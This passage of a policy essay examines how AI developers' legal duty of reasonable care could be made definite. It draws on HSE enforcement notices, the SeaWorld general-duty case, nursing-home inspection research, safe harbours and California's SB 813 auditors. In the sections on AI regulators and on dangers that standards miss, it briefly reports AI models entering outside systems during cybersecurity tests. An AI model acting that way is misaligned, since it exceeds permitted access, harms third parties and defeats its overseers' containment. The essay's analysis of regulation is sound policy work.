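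This makes a duty enforceable without making it clearer. It could also be unfair. A developer that had honestly weighed a fourth week of testing and decided against it might be convicted because nobody could prove how useful the week would have been. That risk is smaller in a mine or a warehouse, where an engineer can usually estimate how much a guard rail would have cost and what it would have prevented.

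### Inspectors and their notices

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates most British workplaces. Its inspectors can make an employer change its practices without going to court. They can issue a prohibition notice to stop an activity they believe could cause serious injury, or an improvement notice that gives the employer a deadline to fix a breach of the law. An improvement notice can also set out the steps to take. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but ignoring a notice is a crime.

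HSE used both in 2026 against a company that checked workers' health for other employers. Inspectors found that untrained and unsupervised staff were carrying out the checks and might miss early signs of asthma or hearing loss in people exposed to wood dust and noise. They stopped the work and then required the company to fix specific failings, such as the lack of a clear procedure for reporting bad results. HSE had never issued a prohibition notice to this kind of business before.

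A notice solves the problem that defeated the FTC because the employer receives an order about particular work at a particular site, even though the inspector relies on a broad duty to decide that something is wrong. If they disagree about whether a precaution is reasonable, they can argue about it in the tribunal before anyone faces punishment for breaking the notice.

Most enforcement happens through notices. Inspectors issued over 4,400 of them in the year to March 2025, about 18 for every prosecution, according to the HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025). HSE completed 246 prosecutions that year and won convictions in 96% of them, and courts imposed more than £33 million in fines. At its annual meeting in July 2026, HSE reported 250 prosecutions, an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines over the previous 12 months, according to Gordons'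 *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

These figures are strong evidence that prosecutors can prove breaches of British safety law, but they overstate how well the general duty works by itself because they include prosecutions under detailed regulations. In 2025, for example, a court fined British Airways more than £3 million under rules about working at height, after two baggage handlers fell while unloading aircraft. HSE also chooses which cases to bring, and many defendants plead guilty, so a high conviction rate is weak evidence of how a court would decide a close case.

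Some of the clearest cases rest on the general duty. Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions* describes how Cambridgeshire County Council ran buses at speed on a concrete track beside a path for walkers and cyclists. The crossings were poorly lit, and the buses ran too close to the path. Three people died over ten years. The council didn't carry out a risk assessment until 2016, several years after the route opened, and it appealed against enforcement action instead of dealing with the danger. It pleaded guilty and paid a £6 million fine. The council clearly should have installed better lighting, even without a definition of "reasonably practicable".

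Enforcement also depends on money and staff. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prosecuted 361 cases in 2018/19 and 216 in 2022/23, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reported that HSE's enforcement notices fell from about 7,000 to 4,400 in the year to March 2025. The legal duty stayed the same throughout, so its wording can't explain either drop.

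### Numbers for a tolerable risk

HSE has also put figures on how much risk is too much. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, suggested that a yearly risk of death is normally intolerable above one in 1,000 for a worker, and above one in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an employer has to keep reducing the risk until any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate. For an industrial site where one accident could kill 50 people or more, HSE set the limit on the chance of such an accident at one in 5,000 a year.

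The figures are guidelines and do not replace the legal duty. But they help determine whether an activity is too dangerous to carry on at all, a question that negligence law mostly does not address.

In the earlier example, the AI developer's model had a 0.5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, which is equivalent to 100 deaths if each life is worth $10 million. If the model had the same chance of killing 100 people within a year, the risk would be 25 times HSE's limit for a major accident. The effective test would cut the chance to 0.2%, which is all that the Hand formula would require, but the risk would still be ten times the limit. A regulator using HSE's figures would tell the developer not to release the model until it had reduced the risk much further.

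The hard part is establishing that the chance is 0.2%. An engineer at a chemical plant can calculate such a chance from the failure rates of valves, pumps and alarms, which have long records. AI developers have no comparable records, and a precise limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it.

HSE does have some experience regulating the risk of rare disasters, though. Operators of major chemical sites and offshore installations have to write safety reports, and HSE's specialists assess them without waiting for an accident. HSE completed 158 of the 186 assessments due in 2025/26 on time (HSE, 2026). An assessor can criticise a missing shut-off valve or an untested alarm even if the estimate of the overall risk is unreliable.

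### A killer whale as a workplace hazard

American workplace law relies much more on detailed rules, but Congress added a general duty for dangers those rules don't cover. Under the "general duty clause" of a 1970 act, employers must keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The government must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to remove or substantially reduce it.

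In *National Realty* (1973), a foreman died after riding on the outside of a loader. A federal appeals court held that the government must specify the steps an employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. It threw out the citation because the government had not proved what better training or supervision would have involved. Because inspectors have to name the precaution the employer failed to take, the general duty clause is much closer to negligence law than section 40 is.

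Regulators can still win cases under a general duty. In 2010 a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool at SeaWorld in Orlando and killed her. No regulation covered performing with whales, so inspectors cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and said it should have kept trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance during shows. SeaWorld argued that its training programme had already made the work safe, that close contact was essential to its business, and that the clause was too vague to apply to it.

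In *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the citation by two votes to one. SeaWorld's records showed that it had recognised the danger. Whales had injured trainers before, and the company had special precautions for Tilikum, who had been involved in earlier deaths. Barriers and distance were feasible because SeaWorld already used them with him to some extent, and it had kept trainers out of the water with its other whales since Brancheau's death. The court rejected the complaint about vagueness on the same facts, because a company with written safety procedures for a danger can hardly claim it didn't know the law might require some.

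Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He compared whale shows to American football and motor racing, where the danger is part of the attraction, and thought the Labor Department should not be the one to decide that such work was too risky. In July 2025 the department proposed to limit the clause along similar lines, by exempting dangers an employer could not remove without fundamentally changing a professional sport or performance.

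AI developers might likewise say that danger is inseparable from building very capable models. Their argument would be weaker, because whale trainers know the risk and choose the job, while most of the people a dangerous model might harm would have had no say in its release.

The evidence in *SeaWorld* would transfer to AI more easily. Developers publish frameworks that name the dangers that worry them, such as help with biological weapons, so a state could readily show that a company recognised those dangers. That could discourage companies from writing their worries down. Viscusi's experiments suggested a similar effect for cost-benefit memos. A law that requires every large developer to publish a framework reduces the problem, because those developers can no longer stay silent. After an administrative judge reduced the penalty in *SeaWorld*, the company owed only $7,000 for the whale hazard,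 so the order to keep trainers at a distance mattered far more than the fine.

### Nursing homes in Australia and America

Even if regulators can enforce a broad duty, two inspectors might apply it differently. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) tested this in nursing homes. In 1987, Australia had replaced its requirements with 31 broad standards, such as respecting residents' dignity and providing a "homelike environment". The Braithwaites at first agreed with critics that these standards were too vague to enforce, and were rather embarrassed to describe them to American inspectors, who had hundreds of precise rules.

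They then had an experienced nurse visit 50 Australian homes at the same time as the official inspectors. The nurse and the inspectors were not allowed to discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability coefficient for a home's total score, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93, and it rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before conferring.

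American studies had found much less agreement about which rules a home had broken:

| Study | Homes | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, two states | 50 | Reliability of total scores | 0.93 |
| Wisconsin, state and federal teams | 20 | Share of all cited failings that both teams cited | 8% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Share of all cited failings that both teams cited | 58% |
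| Tennessee | 21 | Share of the first team's citations that the second repeated | 25% |

The Braithwaites blamed the number of American rules. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal rules, and with state rules included, most inspectors had over a thousand to check. Nobody could remember them all, so inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong, then searched for a rule to cite, and might find one, three or none. One team thought a home's food problems looked so bad that it wanted to leave them to a dietician, so it rated the home as meeting every dietary rule. The dietician came two weeks later and failed the home on many of the same rules. Adding rules had increased the inspectors' discretion by giving them more to choose from.

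Australian inspection teams could go through all 31 standards, list the positive and negative evidence on each, and collect more where they had too little. They had to explain their ratings to the nursing home's managers, and an appeal panel could look at their worksheets. The managers also knew what inspectors were looking for. About 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards, and when 410 of them rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors 92% of the time on average.

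The table exaggerates the gap, because two inspectors can give the same total score while disagreeing about individual standards. A rough calculation makes the countries' figures comparable. The average home in the Australian study met 18 standards and failed 13. Suppose the nurse and the team agreed about 27 of the 31, close to the rate for the homelike environment, and each found two failings the other missed. Both would then have found 11 of the 15 failings, or 73%, which is somewhat better than the 58% in New York and Massachusetts. On the measure used in Tennessee, the Australian figure would be 85%, compared with 84% for the New York and Massachusetts teams.

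Those American teams visited together, as the Australians did. In Wisconsin the federal team came a month later on average, and some homes had changed in the meantime. But the second teams in both Wisconsin and Tennessee found more failings than the first, so it is hard to attribute the difference to homes fixing their problems. An earlier Wisconsin project is also good evidence for the Braithwaites' explanation, because it compared methods within one state. Pairs of professionals using just 11 criteria agreed fairly well about a home's quality, with a reliability of 0.78, but the number of failings official inspectors cited was only weakly related to that quality.

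The study therefore shows that broad standards need not be less consistent, though it does not prove that they are always more so. A review for the UK government found little other research that systematically compares the two approaches, and noted that most real systems mix them.

Consistent ratings can also be inaccurate. The Braithwaites give the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long. They suspected that inspectors in different Australian states gave different ratings. Consistent inspection did not guarantee good care in later decades either. In 2019, inspectors found that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa, the country's largest provider, failed health and safety standards (Sheehy, 2019, *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*).

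### What AI regulators have to work with

HSE had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024/25, and its inspectors can enter workplaces uninvited. No American state has anything like this for frontier AI. California dropped its planned agency from SB 1047 before the veto, and New York's new office will mostly handle company disclosures. The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which is about as open-ended as a duty of reasonable care. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had powers to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers that don't comply.

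A frontier AI regulator would not need thousands of inspectors, because there are few developers. Four METR researchers learned a good deal in 11 weeks at Anthropic, though the company decided what they could publish. An official team of 50 could examine every major release if it had a legal right to the evidence. The greater problem would be hiring people who understand the models as well as the developers' staff do.

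Changing the burden of proof would be easier than increasing the supply of experts. SB 1047 left the burden with the Attorney General, and Colorado's repealed act favored the defendant with a presumption of reasonable care. A legislature could instead follow section 40 and make a developer prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. This would be harsh on small firms, but the laws in California and New York cover only large ones, which hold nearly all the relevant records. Reversing the burden would also raise fewer objections for civil penalties than it does in criminal trials under section 40.

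Inspectors and guidance are useful partly because the same dangers keep coming up. HSE carried out 14,927 proactive inspections in 2025/26, and in its surveys of the firms it visited, at least nine in ten said the inspector had given practical advice. Those answers may partly reflect politeness towards a regulator, but an inspector who has seen hundreds of unguarded saws knows what a guard costs and whether it works. The Australian inspectors and directors of nursing had similar shared experience. AI regulators have no such experience of catastrophes, and waiting to acquire it would mean allowing the harm that regulation is meant to prevent.

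Regulators could work out what reasonable care requires from smaller incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests, a regulator with the powers of Britain's Health and Safety Executive could have prohibited further tests until the company had checked that they were cut off from the internet. The notice would have been specific enough for a court to enforce, and other developers could have read it before running their own tests. The regulator would have found it much harder to write a notice specifying how many weeks a developer must spend looking for an ability that no model had yet shown.

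## Making the standard more definite

An inspector's notice can settle what reasonable care requires of one company. A legislature or regulator could settle this in advance for every developer, for example by requiring a network check before each cybersecurity test, but someone would first have to find out which checks are worth requiring.

### When a rule is worth writing

In Kaplow's analysis, rules cost more to write and standards cost more to use, so the better choice depends heavily on how often a question comes up. It makes sense to pay an engineer to study a road and set a speed limit because thousands of drivers use it every day. Few of them will ever drive with a passenger who is bleeding to death, so a standard is better for that case.

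In a hypothetical example, an agency spends $5 million on research to set the length of one safety test. Without a rule, a developer spends $250,000 on lawyers and experts before each release to decide how long a reasonable company would test. With a rule, it spends $50,000. The rule saves $200,000 per release and pays for itself after 25 releases, or 15 months if developers together release 20 models a year. But if new models make the test useless after a year, the rule will have saved only $4 million, less than it cost. The calculation also leaves out the harm from a badly chosen rule, which might require the same three weeks of testing for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

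### Too much care or too little

Uncertainty about the legal standard also leads companies to take more care in some cases and less in others. The usual reference is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). An earlier working paper, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics.

Suppose a developer tests for *w* weeks at a cost of *c(w)*, which leaves an expected harm of *L(w)* and a chance *p(w)* that a court will find the developer careless. The best choice for everyone minimizes *c(w) + L(w)*, but the developer will choose the *w* that minimizes *c(w) + p(w)L(w)*. It may test too little because it sometimes escapes paying for the harm it causes, or too much because an extra week can lower its chance of having to pay at all.

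In the following example, also invented, a week of testing costs $1 million, and the expected harm with no testing is $13 million. A careless developer pays for all the harm. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Developer's cost if all juries require 3 weeks | Developer's cost if juries require 2, 3 or 4 weeks | Developer's cost if juries require 0 or 6 weeks |
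|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 6.88 | **5.25** |
| 3 | 5.00 | **8.00** | **3.00** | 4.25 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 8.50 | 4.00 | **4.00** | 6.25 |

Three weeks of testing is best for everyone, because a fourth week would cost $1 million and prevent only $500,000 of expected harm. A developer that knows juries require three weeks of testing will test for that long.

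Suppose instead that a quarter of juries would accept two weeks, half would require three and a quarter would require four. The developer will test for four weeks, because the fourth week removes a 25% chance of paying for all the harm. If half the juries would accept no testing and half would require six weeks, the developer will test for only two. Testing for anywhere from one to four weeks leaves it with the same 50% chance of losing, so each extra week saves it only half the cost of the harm prevented. Six weeks would satisfy every jury but would cost $6 million. The average requirement is three weeks in all these cases.

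Over-testing depends on how courts calculate damages. Calfee and Craswell found that it disappears if a careless company pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. Under that rule, if some juries require two weeks of testing, some three and some four, testing for three weeks would cost the developer about $3.1 million, compared with $4 million for four. Courts move closer to that rule when they make claimants prove what harm the missing precaution would have prevented. Risk-averse managers are more inclined to over-test, however, because they will pay more to avoid a large bill.

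Companies may want more definite law even if it isn't more lenient. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), legal uncertainty makes firms worse off when authorities are more likely to pursue large violations than small ones.

### Guidance and presumptions

The mildest way to reduce the uncertainty is for a regulator to publish advice. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance every year on preventing unreasonable risks. The guidance could have included specific requirements under the developers' duties. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve it. The board would have included experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, and a member from the AI industry, but no member could have had a financial interest in a company the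 board regulated.

The agency and the board would have been the first to judge what careful developers should do. But developers would only have had to consider the guidance, so a company could have tested for two weeks when the guidance recommended three, and a court would have decided whether that was reasonable. The Attorney General could also have sought penalties for violations from January 2026, a year before the first guidance was due.

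Under Colorado's repealed act, taking certain steps, such as assessing a system's effects, created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court had to find that care was reasonable unless the other side disproved it. The legislature chose the steps, so it made the main judgement about what to do, but a court could still find that they weren't enough.

A presumption like this has a limited effect, because whoever accuses a company of carelessness usually has to prove it anyway. It is still useful because the argument starts with whether the company did the things on the list, which the company's records should show. It would matter more if the state needed unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

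### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio went further in a 2018 data security law. A business that loses customers' data has a defence to a negligence claim if it had a written security programme and followed it. The programme must "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. This kind of defence is called a safe harbour, and Ohio does not require any business to use it.

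Framework writers make most of the judgements here. A court still has to decide whether a programme reasonably conforms, and what the law requires depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. But a framework gives a judge much more guidance than the word "reasonable" alone. For example, it might require a list of every device on the network, and a court can check whether the business has one.

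A state could name NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a similar law. The framework tells companies to identify and measure their risks but lets them decide how much risk to accept. A developer that tests for a week and one that tests for two months could both be following it.

### California's private certifiers

Private bodies could make more specific judgements. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme in which the government would license several private organisations to check whether developers met a "heightened standard of care". Developers that passed would gain protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

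California's SB 813 began as a broader version of this idea. As it stood in March 2025, the bill would have had the Attorney General choose the certifiers and made certification a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence would have applied even when the harm did not result from misuse by users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, objected that the defence gave developers near-total immunity.

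In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A claimant could have overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Like Colorado's presumption, it would probably have changed little.

Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no presumption and no defence. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If a model causes harm, the fact that it was audited under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 used almost the same words about the quality of a developer's protocol.

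Under this act, the agency judges the auditors, the auditors judge the models, and a court decides how much weight to give the audit. An auditor proposes its own tests and measures when it applies. The act defines who may audit much more clearly than what counts as a safe model. Working groups will advise on identifying standards, but no provision directly requires the agency to publish standards for the models. An earlier draft would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

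On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

Other legislatures have moved towards compulsory audits. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The bill requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have complied with it, which largely means that they have published and followed their own frameworks. The federal FRONTIER Act would give its licensed assessors the harder task of judging whether the risk itself is acceptable.

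### The European code

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Following the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show the Commission's AI Office that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign must show this another way. The safety chapter names risks that every signatory must assess, including help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. It also requires outside evaluations in many cases and a report on each model.

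The code leaves the hardest judgement to the developer, which must set and justify its own levels of acceptable risk and decide whether a model stays within them. The AI Office can reject the justification. A signatory knows which risks to study and which documents to write, but it may not know whether three weeks of testing is enough until the Office has reviewed its justification.

### The careful and competent driver

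Britain has tried to define acceptable safety for self-driving vehicles by comparing them with human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The transport secretary must consider those principles before authorising a vehicle. The phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, as *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains, so British courts have plenty of experience applying it.

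The comparison still restates a standard of reasonableness, and people disagree about how demanding it is. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the comparison and 39% opposed it. Some thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired, while others feared that machines could not reach it. The government's latest consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The paper proposes to judge vehicles mostly by behaviour, such as how well they anticipate hazards and adapt to road conditions. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority has the more concrete idea that a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

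Crash data could make the benchmark measurable. The consultation paper cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi operator, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

These figures compare Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, not careful ones, but the gap is so large that an exact definition of a careful driver may not be necessary. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, a fleet with 85% fewer than average would easily meet the standard. It would fail only if careful drivers had less than 15% of the average number.

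Crash data are less useful for deciding whether to authorise a new vehicle, which has no record on British roads. Britain has about one road death for every 200 million miles of traffic, so a fleet would need to drive around 600 million miles without a death before regulators could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. Its software would probably change many times before then. Behaviour tests are therefore a sensible way to decide on a first release, and crash data can provide a check afterwards. The act also requires the government to assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year.

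The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and ministers plan to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

There is no benchmark like the careful driver for developers of frontier models. People were driving long before machines did, and their crashes show roughly how much danger society tolerates in return for the use of cars. There is no comparable record of people advising millions of strangers at once, nor an accepted rate of AI catastrophes. Comparing a developer with a "careful and competent developer" would only restate the reasonable person standard.

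Some narrower comparisons are possible. A hospital could compare a model's diagnoses with those of doctors. SB 1047 also set up a comparison with other sources by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer could test this by giving one group of novices its model and another group only a search engine, then comparing their plans for making a pathogen. The experiment would measure how much danger the model adds. Somebody would still have to decide how much added danger to allow, without a careful human's record to use as a benchmark.

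### Standards that go out of date

Critics of fixed standards point out that AI changes faster than committees can update the standards. Ball notes that companies update their models almost weekly, and that thresholds based on a model's initial training missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. He would therefore regulate the company and its safety practices instead of each model. The 2025 amendments to SB 813, by contrast, clarified that certifiers would approve particular models and applications.

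Lawmakers can require regular updates. Ohio gives businesses a year to comply when a framework changes. California's new act requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and the 2025 version would have made certifiers specify which changes to a model required a new certificate. Such provisions help, although a year is a long time in frontier model development. Waiting for the science to settle could also delay learning which standards work. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was not obvious what standards third-party testers should use, and that the way to learn was to try some. By June 2026 it wanted compulsory independent evaluation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

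### Who pays the certifier

A certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients. The 2025 bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of others would qualify. Under the bill, applicants would also have audited their own independence from the industry.

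Ball, who was a fellow at Fathom, thought competition could help, because certifiers could try different methods while the government guarded against a race to the bottom. Whether it helps depends on how much a lax certifier has to lose, and under the 2025 bill the worst penalty was losing its designation. The act that passed lets auditors take fees from the companies they assess but bans any payment that depends on the result. This stops a developer from paying for a favorable result, though it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Anthropic has suggested paying evaluators from government money or a common fund, which would address the problem more directly.

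Excluding the industry also has a drawback. TechNet, a trade group, complained that certifiers without industry members might write unworkable standards. California's compromise is to put engineers from rival AI companies in working groups with safety experts.

### Dangers the standard misses

A safe harbour could protect a company that knows its product is dangerous. The California Senate Judiciary Committee imagined a taxi company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system and put the cars on the road anyway. Under the 2025 bill, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars could not have sued the company or the developer, because neither intended to kill anyone.

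It would be better to withdraw the protection from a company that stops testing or fails to report what it finds than from one that knew of the danger. If knowing of the danger removed the protection, a company would be legally safer if it stopped looking for faults once it had its certificate. The protection could also be narrower. Ball's proposal covers only misuse by users, so it would not have protected a developer whose model broke into a wholesaler's computers during the developer's own test.

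California avoided the problem by treating an audit as evidence. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the 2025 bill, had argued that courts could already give a company credit for following good standards. But developers get less in return for paying for an audit under this approach, so fewer may volunteer for one.

### Moving the judgement somewhere else

Under all these devices, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" meant in the 2025 bill, much as critics of SB 1047 had asked about reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found the bill's definition of a certifier circular, because it meant an organisation that the Attorney General had designated as a certifier.

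Moving the judgement to a certifier can still be useful, because a certifier can decide before a release, when the developer can run another test, whereas a jury decides after the harm. A certifier can also employ experts and compare several companies' methods, and its requirement would settle the two engineers' argument about three weeks of testing.

The drawback of a more definite standard is that a mistake can affect more companies. A jury that accepts too little testing gets one case wrong, but if a certifier requires two weeks of testing when five are needed, every company that relies on it may release a model too soon.
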